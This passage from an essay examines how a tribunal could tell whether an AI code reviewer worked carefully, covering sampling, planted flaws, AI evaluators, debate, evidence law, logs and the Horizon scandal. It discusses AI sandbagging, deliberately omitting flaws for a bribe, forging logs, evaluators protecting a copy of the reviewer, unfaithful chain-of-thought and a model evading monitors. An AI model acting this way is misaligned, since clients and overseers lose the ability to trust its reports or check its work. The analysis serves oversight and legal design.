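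Experts also disagree. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. If clients could sue whenever one expert called the work substandard, they would sometimes win because of which expert they happened to hire.

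Conference reviewers are hurried, and NeurIPS does not expect them to check every line, so a paid expert with a week should do better. A tribunal can also consult several experts. If three experts are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time, at three times the cost.

What the tribunal asks probably matters more. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI agents search software for bugs and had a panel of AI judges check their reports. The researchers graded 180 of the reports without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports where both reached a conclusion. People can often find out whether a bug is real by running the program, whereas judging whether a review is good depends on how much weight each expert gives to different failings. But narrow questions do not always produce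 agreement. When the same team checked 100 entries in its own list of past bugs, a human rejected 12 and an AI rejected 17, with only six in common.

AI-written reviews did not speed up expert developers' own review in a controlled study cited in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). Developers who had them found more minor problems than developers without them, but no additional serious ones.

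### Repeating the job

The company could give the same code to a second reviewer and compare the two reports. A second review by a human team might cost as much as the first, but an AI can repeat a review cheaply. Deciding what the differences between the reports mean is harder.

Paina and colleagues took 20 open-source programs as they stood at the start of 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the programs' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked AI agents based on ten different models to audit the old versions. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs. An agent that audited a whole program in one session found less than 1%, so the researchers divided the files into small groups and had agents audit each group separately. Fewer than 9% of the agents' findings matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed, but a panel of AI judges checked a sample of the other findings and confirmed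 84% of them as real.

So a second review will very often find real bugs that the first one missed, even if the first reviewer worked hard, and an honest AI could be wrongly accused of skimping. The researchers also ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at different levels of reasoning effort, which is a fair stand-in for skimping. At the lowest setting it cost $8 to audit all 20 programs and found 5.3% of the bugs. At the highest it cost $131 and found 17.3%. The low-effort run therefore missed about 95% of the bugs and the high-effort run about 83%. A missed bug is only 1.15 times as likely after low effort as after high effort, far below the ratio of three that was too weak to shift the burden of proof in the earlier example.

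The number of findings is more informative than any single miss. Luna reported 2,027 bugs at the lowest setting and 6,636 at the highest. If the AI in the code review promised a certain level of effort, the company could run the same model five times at that level. If each run reported between 30 and 45 genuine flaws, a report that listed twelve would look like skimping. The company has to confirm the flaws before counting them, because the share of valid findings varies by model, from 64% to 95% in Paina and colleagues' sample. The comparison fails if the AI also sandbags in the new runs.

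Testing a second system can also help the AI's defence. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their two projects with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. If a contract requires the care of a comparable system, the second failure suggests that the first agent did about as well as comparable systems would.

Two reviews can also provide an estimate of how many flaws nobody has found, through a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the second reviewer finds ten flaws, and six of them are among the AI's original twelve. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first list, so if the two searched independently, it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total at about 20, of which the AI missed about eight.

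The estimate is too low if both reviewers look in the same places. In Paina and colleagues' data, even among bugs of the same type, separate runs of Luna overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes. If the second reviewer is a similar AI and nine of its ten flaws are on the first list, the estimated total falls to about 13. The company would then believe the AI had missed one flaw when it had missed eight.

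### Checking a random sample

An expert who cannot afford to review 1,000 files can choose 50 at random and examine them closely. If a full second review costs $40,000, reviewing the sample costs roughly $2,000. Sampling reduces the amount of expert work, but the expert still has to be good enough to find what the AI missed in those 50 files.

The sample has to include files where the AI reported nothing, because checking only the twelve reported flaws would show whether the AI raises false alarms but not whether it misses flaws. In *SecDrift* (2026), a study of security in AI-written code, two automated scanners flagged nothing in six categories of program. Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 90 of those programs by hand and found flaws that the scanners had missed, especially weak encryption and openings for attackers to insert scripts into web pages.

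Sampling is good at detecting widespread skimping. If the AI was supposed to list minor bugs as well as serious ones but skipped half the files, about 25 of the 50 sampled files will be ones it skipped, and the expert should find many unreported bugs in them. If the sample is chosen only after the AI delivers its report, the AI cannot avoid this by working carefully only on the files it expects to be checked.

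Sampling is less useful for detecting rare defects, so it gives little reassurance to a company worried about one disastrous flaw. If only one file in 1,000 contains the thirteenth flaw, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Even if an expert examines 100 files and finds that the AI missed nothing in them, the expert can conclude with 95% confidence only that the AI missed something in fewer than about 3% of all the files, which could still be nearly 30 files.

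If attackers offer the AI $10,000 to leave out one flaw and the chance of detection is 5%, the AI must stand to lose at least $200,000 if the flaw is discovered for the bribe to be unattractive. An honest AI that overlooked the flaw would face the same loss. The expert can raise the chance of detection by checking every file that handles passwords or payments and sampling the rest, but a dishonest AI can anticipate this and leave out a flaw in another file. Some flaws arise from how several files work together, so an expert who reads files one at a time may miss them even when the sample includes all the files involved.

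### Planted flaws

Before the review begins, a neutral engineer could add ten flaws to a copy of the code and keep a private list of them. The AI would know that the code may contain planted flaws but not where they are or what they look like. When the AI delivers its report, the engineer would count how many of the ten it includes.

Suppose the AI finds eight of the ten planted flaws and twelve real ones. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, the AI probably found about 80% of the real ones too, which means the code contained about 15 and the AI missed about three. The same test can help a tribunal decide whether the AI skimped. If a careful reviewer finds each planted flaw 80% of the time and a skimping one finds it 30% of the time, the tribunal could rule that there was a breach whenever the AI reports five or fewer of the ten. The table shows the error rates for this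 rule and some others, assuming that the AI's chance of finding one flaw does not depend on whether it found the others.

| Chance of finding each flaw, careful and skimping | Flaws planted | Breach if the AI finds | Detection rate | Wrongful-finding rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 5 | 2 or fewer | 84% | 6% |
| 80% and 30% | 10 | 5 or fewer | 95% | 3% |
| 60% and 40% | 10 | 5 or fewer | 83% | 37% |
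| 17.3% and 5.3% | 10 | None | 58% | 15% |
| 17.3% and 5.3% | 100 | 10 or fewer | 98% | 3% |

In the second row, planted flaws do better than the strong reviewer, whose rates were 90% and 10%. The last two rows use Luna's results at its highest and lowest effort. When flaws are that hard to find, ten of them give the tribunal little evidence, and separating careful work from skimped work takes about a hundred. Someone would have to write all hundred and make sure that none reached the company's customers.

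The main weakness is that planted flaws may look planted. An AI that recognises them could report all ten and ignore the rest of the code. One remedy is to use flaws that somebody once made by accident. To build a test for AI code reviewers, Yang and colleagues collected bugs that people had confirmed in real software and traced each one to the change that introduced it. When they checked 40 of the bugs by hand, 37 met their standard for a real bug that a reviewer could have detected. A company could also put back bugs it has fixed in its own private code, which an outside AI is unlikely to have seen in training.

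*BuggyMLE* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can repair machine-learning programs, adds two useful precautions. It measures the effect of each planted bug separately, so nobody can later claim that the bug was harmless. It also includes decoys, which are changes that look suspicious but do no damage. In a security review, decoys would expose an AI that reports everything unusual in the hope of catching the planted flaws.

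Planted flaws do not catch an AI that deliberately omits one particular flaw. An AI working for the attackers could review everything else perfectly and score ten out of ten. The test also needs an honest engineer to plant the flaws, because a client that planted its own could make them impossible to find and then demand a refund.

The pass mark also has to rise as the technology improves. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested a Microsoft-owned review tool on code with labelled security flaws and found that it frequently missed serious ones, including one that allows a classic database attack. By July 2026, the best reviewer in Yang and colleagues' tests found 71.9% of bugs, up from 47.7% for the best one in February. The fairest pass mark therefore comes from running comparable systems on the same planted flaws at the time of the review.

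### AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is another AI that reads the delivered work and judges it. It costs little, and in some tasks it can detect more than most people would. Yang and colleagues counted a bug as found if an AI reviewer included it among its first five comments. The best system, Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code went into use and 64.2% of those that humans had noticed only afterwards. On private company code, the AI reviewers' performance dropped by as much as 25.5%, partly because understanding the bugs there more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

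These figures are detection rates. The test did not penalise false alarms, so a reviewer that raised four imaginary problems for each real bug would have scored as well as one that found the same bugs with no false alarms. The Kirgis study has a similar limitation. Its agents had to submit their drafts to several AI reviewers, and the agents' own reviewing software never recommended acceptance. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the software recognised poor quality or would have rejected anything. The software was also milder than the human experts, usually recommending a "weak reject" where they rejected the paper outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. The AI reviews raised many of the experts' objections, but presented fatal and trivial ones as equally important.

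A tribunal does not have to rely on an evaluator's general accuracy if the evaluator supplies evidence a person can check. Paina and colleagues told their AI judges to demonstrate each bug by making the program fail on an input a real user might enter. If an evaluator claims that anyone can reset an administrator's password through an old link, a technician can try the link.

That helps the client more than it helps the AI. A technician can confirm a missed flaw in an afternoon, but no similar check can confirm that a review was careful. An honest AI in the fee dispute therefore has to rely on the evaluator's judgment, so the wrongful-finding rate matters a great deal.

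### Debate before a weaker judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise powerful AI. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so that a judge who knows less than they do can reach a reliable verdict. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can only question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges did worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A client who has only the AI's own account of its work is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

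Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test with 507 participants across several versions. In the basic version, each person chose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

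The 16-point improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than tossing a coin. A tribunal with that accuracy, equally likely to err in either direction, would find breach in 57.6% of bad cases and 42.4% of good ones. That 15-point gap is the same as the weak reviewer's, so a stake of about $200,000 would again be needed to outweigh a saving of $30,000. When Carro and colleagues combined the participants' answers by a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3%, which would widen the gap to 31 points and reduce the necessary stake to about $98,000.

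Participants who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were more reliable than the rest, and were right 74% of the time. A tribunal could rule on the evidence only when it was that confident, which resembles a higher standard of proof, and decide the other cases on the burden of proof. Real judges also have advantages the participants lacked, including more time, documents and the chance to ask questions.

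Debate did less for AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. When three copies of the same model had to agree on an answer, they became less accurate as they discussed it, and correct members gave in to a mistaken majority more often than mistaken members gave in to a correct one. The accuracy of seven-member panels drawn from different models rose from 58.3% to 64.3%.

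*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the code review. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers knew the right answer from tests or from the puzzle's key. In three of five combinations of models, judges with a critic accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often than judges without one, and rejected correct solutions about as often. For a tribunal, that would mean a higher detection rate with almost no rise in wrongful findings.

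In the other two combinations the critic made no difference, because it was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge often stopped checking for itself once it had the critic's opinion. In one combination, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's opinion like a witness's testimony instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the advice to test the critic's claims is sensible for human tribunals too. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, so a tribunal may not need to pay for long exchanges.

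A less adversarial format than debate may work better for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. This improved on debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate for stronger ones.

In the code review, the company's critic might claim that a password-reset link never expires. The AI would answer, and a technician would try the link. If the critic found nothing, the strength of that evidence would depend on the critic's ability. The best system in Paina and colleagues' audit found about a fifth of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, so a critic finding nothing is weak evidence that the review was complete.

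### Evaluators with the same blind spots

Repetition, majority votes and panels of judges work best when the runs or judges make different mistakes, but AI systems often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models shared more of their errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

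Switching to another company's model may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider, contrary to the 2025 result on developers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

Consulting several AIs adds less information when they make similar errors. Suppose a client asks three AIs whether a forecaster's probability for next year's wheat price was reasonable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three leading models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean identical errors and 0 unrelated ones. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models is about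 as informative as consulting 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 for three humans with a correlation of 0.2.

Shared blind spots hurt the client more than an honest AI reviewer. If the reviewer and the evaluator both overlook the same kind of flaw, the evaluator will pass a deficient review. The honest AI is safer because a similar evaluator is less likely to condemn its work. Shared errors may even be a defence under a promise of reasonable care, since it is hard to call a reviewer careless for missing a flaw that every comparable system misses. When a similar evaluator does disagree with the reviewer, the disagreement deserves more attention than agreement would, especially if it points to a flaw that someone can reproduce.

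An evaluator can also have interests of its own. It may belong to the reviewer's competitor, or it may be a copy of the reviewer that shares its goals and protects it. The tribunal can choose the evaluator at random after delivery, use human experts for part of the work, and pay a critic only for flaws that a technician confirms. It can also plant reviews already known to be careful or skimped and check how the evaluator judges them. If the evaluator flags 45 of 50 skimped reviews and 5 of 50 careful ones as skimped, it has the same error rates as the strong reviewer, at least for reviews of that kind.

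### Whether a court would admit an AI evaluator's verdict

Even an accurate evaluator is of little use in a lawsuit if the judge will not admit its verdict as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, argues that these rules are mostly adequate for AI, because experts already have to show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

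Bellin worries about the gap left when someone who is not an expert gives evidence about an AI's output. For example, the company's manager might tell the court that an AI evaluator called the review superficial. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers AI output in a civil case today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on reliability. One way to authenticate it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is with evidence that a system produces accurate results, which sounds like a test of reliability. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines how federal courts have used that rule since 2020 and discusses the complaint that its wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

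Proposed Rule 707 would close the gap. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, it would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if the same opinion from a human would count as expert testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers, would be exempt. The rule would cover an AI evaluator's opinion of a code review.

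The rule is not in force. The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee's May 2026 agenda book records two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026)). In June 2026 its parent committee declined to recommend action and sent the proposal back for more study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. By October, Bellin was saying that the proposal had not survived its comment period.

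The American Bar Association called the draft redundant, and the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). An association of trial lawyers feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics expected that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts they would need. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, defended the idea but suggested that "computer-generated conclusions" would describe what the draft covered better than "machine-generated evidence".

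With or without Rule 707, the company's safest course is to have a human expert run the evaluator and testify about the result. The AI's lawyer would then ask how often the evaluator wrongly flags careful code reviews as skimped. Published tests mostly measure how many bugs a system finds, so the company would probably have to run its own test on careful and skimped reviews. The evaluator's developer might also refuse to explain how it works. National Law Review notes that many of the best analysis tools are proprietary, and that a hearing on reliability would probably require their makers to disclose error rates and training data. A court could therefore exclude a better evaluator and admit a weaker one whose developer disclosed more.

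The difficulty largely disappears if the evaluator leads the expert to a flaw the expert can reproduce. The expert can then testify about the flaw from their own knowledge, so the court doesn't need the evaluator's verdict. Arbitrators usually don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence, so they could consider the verdict directly and decide how much weight to give it.

If AIs could be parties to lawsuits, the draft rule, read literally, would also cover the reviewing AI's own opinion that its work was thorough, because that opinion is machine-generated and would be expert testimony if a human gave it. An AI that could not afford an expert might have to prove its own reliability before the court would consider that opinion.

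## Evidence from the AI's records and reasoning

A finished report shows little about how its author produced it. In the Kirgis study, the agents' unused budget was visible in the spending records but not in the papers. An AI can leave far more records of its work than a human reviewer can, and a tribunal could use them to decide whether the AI worked carefully and described its work honestly.

An AI reviews code by sending commands to tools, for example to open a file or run a test, and the software that carries out the commands can log each one with its time and result. The company that supplies the computing power measures how much is used so it can bill for it. The AI may also save notes and drafts, and many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer. The developer usually keeps a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds.

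### Logs, drafts and saved models

Logs are better evidence that an AI skipped something than that it worked carefully. Suppose the log in the break-in dispute lists 940 of the 1,000 files, and the file with the thirteenth flaw is not among them. If the log is complete, the AI never opened that file, and any claim to have read everything was false. If the log lists all 1,000 files, it shows only that their text went into the model's input. The list would look the same whether the AI worked out what every function does or passed over most of them.

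The honest AI's tests help it more in the fee dispute. The report lists the twelve attacks that worked, but the log may also contain several hundred that failed, which are most of what the company paid for. If the log shows that the program rejected thirty expired password-reset links, a technician can try those links again to check the result.

Computing bills are also some evidence of effort, since the low-effort run in Paina and colleagues' audit cost a small fraction of the high-effort one. If an AI charged for a thorough review but used as little computing as the low-effort run, there would be reason to doubt that the review was thorough. A large bill is weaker evidence, because an AI can run up the bill by rereading the same file.

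Drafts can be the most damaging record. If a draft lists thirteen flaws and the final report lists twelve, the company will say that the AI hid one. However, the AI may have tested the thirteenth flaw and wrongly concluded that attackers could not reach it, and the log might contain that test. That would be a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but not concealment.

Saved weights let an expert rerun the same model on the same code, which matters in the break-in dispute because the developer may have replaced the model during the year before the attack. The expert also needs the original instructions, tools and settings. Weights can also help authenticate the other records. An expert can use them to calculate how likely the model was to write each passage of a transcript, which should expose a crude forgery.

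### Whether written reasoning reflects the real causes

A model's written reasoning, which researchers call its chain of thought, looks like the best evidence available because it seems to explain why the AI did what it did. A tribunal might find a passage in which the AI decides that checking the password-reset code would take too long and moves on.

The reasons an AI writes down may not be the real ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the model's decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. It warns that a chain of thought can be persuasive without being faithful, and that in legal work plausible reasoning may mask biases a model learned in training.

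In the usual experiment, researchers slip a hint towards a particular answer into a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they know it was one of the causes and can check whether the model mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues that models trained to reason disclosed their use of the hint less than 20% of the time. Something similar could happen in a code review if a programmer left a comment in the password-reset file claiming that a security team had already approved it. The AI might read the comment, skim the file and write that the code "looks standard", without mentioning the comment.

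*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, information in the question reaches the answer through the written steps, so changing the steps should change the answer. An unfaithful model can also go straight from the question to the answer and write a justification that has no effect on the answer.

However, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, according to two 2025 studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). The paper also cites evidence that models can go on "reasoning" long after they have settled on an answer, so a long chain of thought does not prove that the model put in much effort. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A developer therefore cannot certify a model as faithful once and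 rely on that in every dispute.

For a code review, this suggests that the reasoning is most informative where the AI had to work something out, for example how an attacker could combine two small weaknesses. It is least informative about what the AI left out, because skipping a file or dropping a finding takes almost no reasoning.

An admission in the reasoning is therefore strong evidence of skimping, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of careful work. Suppose an AI skimps on 200 of 1,000 reviews and its reasoning reveals this in one case out of five, roughly the rate in the hint experiments. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the rate for skimping is the same. The company would find admissions in 40 of the skimped reviews, but the other 160 would look as clean as the 800 careful ones. A clean record would lower the probability that a review was skimped only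 from 20% to about 17%, so an honest AI could prove very little by producing one.

### The latest models

Written reasoning may be getting less useful as evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model the company released in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so an outsider who reads it is less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

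The second finding is more worrying for contracts, because sandbagging is the breach that a client would most want the reasoning to reveal. OpenAI notes that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its broader tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit would not reassure a company that relied on an AI reviewer, because leaving one flaw off a list takes little reasoning.

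Future model designs could make matters worse. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly so that it can do more of its work before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies adopting and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard.

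Using an AI's reasoning as evidence could also make it less reliable. If a remark such as "I'll skip this one" can cost an AI its fee, the AI has a reason not to write it down, and a developer whose customers keep losing cases has a reason to train such remarks away. The tribunal would then see reasoning that looks more careful, even though the work is not. Developers who monitor reasoning for safety already face this problem, but contracts would add a financial motive.

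### Evidence from inside the model

A model produces its text from a very large set of intermediate numbers, usually called activations. Researchers can train a detector to find a pattern in the activations that separates true statements from ones the model had reason to know were false. In controlled tests, such detectors have done much better than chance. Nobody has to save the activations during the job, because an expert with the model's weights and the full transcript can recompute them.

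If a reliable detector existed, it would help an honest AI far more than a clean chain of thought does. Suppose it flagged 90% of false claims of careful work and 5% of true ones. Among the same 1,000 reviews, it would clear 20 skimped reviews and 760 careful ones, so a cleared review would have only a 2.6% chance of being skimped. It would flag 180 skimped reviews and 40 careful ones, so a flagged review would have an 82% chance of being skimped.

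These invented rates are much easier to achieve in a laboratory than in a lawsuit. Many tests use lies that researchers instructed the model to tell, and a detector trained on them may miss lies the model tells without being instructed to. The detector may also have learned to recognise something that often accompanies lying, such as a conversation about secrets, in which case it could flag an honest review of code that handles secrets. A US court would want to know the detector's error rates on work like the review in dispute.

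The detector also identifies only dishonesty. An AI that carelessly skipped half the files but believes it read them is not lying, so a clean result does not prove that it did the work. The detector would be most useful where the contract promises an honest report or where the remedy depends on intention. Even in those cases, using it requires access to the model's weights, which a developer is unlikely to give a customer's expert because they are its most valuable secret.

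### Records in someone else's hands

The developer or the client normally holds all of this evidence and can alter, lose or withhold it. Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites research suggesting that internal reasoning traces may be more faithful than the output users see, so the reasoning that the developer withholds could be better evidence than the summary.

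In the fee dispute, the company could explain that its servers overwrite logs every thirty days, which would leave even a careful AI with no record of its work.

The closest precedent is the Post Office Horizon case in England, in which one party to a contract controlled the accounts that the other was held responsible for.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Sub-postmasters are self-employed people who run local post offices under contract with the Post Office. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should have. If the till contained less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the system.

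The Post Office also brought civil claims for money. In 2007 it won one against Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, for a shortfall of about £25,000. Castleton had signed the branch accounts, so the judge held that he had to prove they were wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and no way to examine Horizon's internal workings. The order to pay the Post Office's legal costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

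About 550 sub-postmasters finally succeeded in their claim, Bates v Post Office. In the first of his two main judgments of 2019, Mr Justice Fraser held that the standard contract made sub-postmasters responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and rejected the Post Office's argument that they were liable for any shortfall Horizon showed. He also held that the Post Office owed them duties of good faith, including keeping accurate records and investigating shortfalls fairly.

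In the second judgment, on the computer system, Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute (Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025)).

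### The presumption that computers work properly

Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Before that, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's output to show two things: that there was no reason to think misuse had made the output inaccurate, and that the computer was working properly or any fault did not affect the output's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose", and Parliament repealed it. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who wanted the change, because prosecutions could fail on a technicality.

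If a defendant rebuts the presumption, the party relying on the computer has to prove that it worked. Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for rebuttal as low in principle. In practice, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues, a defendant needs evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Sub-postmasters could see that their tills did not match Horizon's figures, but the presumption required them to produce evidence of bugs they could not see.

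It is less clear how far this applies to contract disputes. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, Parliament repealed the equivalent civil rule in 1995 and no presumption replaced it. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, nevertheless treats the presumption as relevant to disputes over payments. Castleton's case suggests that the difference may not matter much. The judge put the burden of proof on him because he had signed the accounts, which left him in the same position as the defendants in the criminal cases.

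In early 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* asked for views on reform. It proposed to limit reform to evidence that software generates, including the output of AI and of accounting systems like Horizon, and to exclude material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs. Probable Futures, a research project based at Northumbria University, went further in its response and said that prosecutors and software developers should have to prove that their systems are reliable.

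Parliament has not reinstated the old rule, section 69. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have done so, but withdrew it while ministers considered an alternative (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). In March, peers discussed a change to the procedural rules for criminal cases that would leave the presumption in place. One peer asked the minister to extend the work to civil cases. Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a glitch could make their case "without having proper access to the system from which the evidence emerged" (Parallel Parliament). The bill became law in May 2026.

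Restoring section 69 might not have been enough anyway. Before Horizon, some branches used a Post Office program called Capture, and in 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that it had caused shortfalls. Patricia Owen, a Capture user, was found guilty in 1998 of stealing £6,000, when section 69 was still in force. She died in 2003, and her case has since gone to the Court of Appeal. Computer Weekly's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* quotes a campaigner who objects that Capture users can't be expected to have kept their documents for over 25 years. A rule that requires proof of reliability depends on how well that proof is checked, and the records may be gone by the time anyone checks.

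### How closely an AI's position resembles a sub-postmaster's

Suppose the company's monitoring software shows that the AI opened 600 files, but the AI says it opened all 1,000. If the tribunal presumes that the software was working, the AI has to find a fault in a system it can no longer enter. Castleton had the same problem. The developer resembles Fujitsu, since it is outside the contract but may have the detailed data and be technically able to change it.

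The comparison breaks down when the AI relies on its own records. An AI party is software, so a presumption that computers work properly could favour it. A dishonest AI could produce a false log and leave the client to prove that it was false. The presumption also would not settle whether the AI was being honest, because an AI that fakes a log may not be malfunctioning. That issue did not arise with Horizon, whose errors were bugs.

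A list of opened files is close to captured evidence if software that the AI does not control makes it automatically. The AI's explanation of why it skipped a file is generated evidence, and a tribunal should seek independent support for it. The American draft Rule 707 (U.S. Courts, 2025) makes a roughly similar distinction and probably wouldn't apply to the list of files.

Sub-postmasters also had advantages that an AI may lack. They remembered what had happened, some kept paperwork, and they could find one another. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in 2009, ten years before the judgments. An AI that loses a fee may not remember the job by the time of the hearing. But if the developer has saved the weights, an expert can rerun the AI and see whether the monitoring software records the files correctly the second time. Copies of the same AI may also have worked for hundreds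 of clients, so comparing complaints could quickly reveal a faulty monitoring system.

### Adverse inference

When a tribunal draws an adverse inference, it assumes that missing evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed or withheld it. An early example is Armory v Delamirie, decided in England in 1722. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. Nobody could then prove their value, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

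Modern courts are more cautious about electronic records, which people delete routinely. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable only if the party that lost it should have kept it for litigation, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and intended to deprive its opponent of it. The information must also be impossible to replace. If the party was only careless, the court can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the other side present evidence about the loss.

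In the fee dispute, a company that wiped the logs after the AI complained would risk a finding that the logs showed careful work. It probably wouldn't face that risk if it had overwritten them on its usual thirty-day schedule before anyone complained. An honest AI therefore has to know that the logs exist and object quickly.

The inference may be too weak to deter a company determined to cheat. If it only leaves the company where the true logs would have left it, the company loses nothing by destroying them and gains if nobody notices. For example, if the company would have to pay a $45,000 fee if the logs survived, and there is a 70% chance that the tribunal learns of the deletion, deleting them lowers its expected payment to $31,500. To remove this incentive, the tribunal would have to add a penalty of more than about $19,000 whenever it detected the deletion.

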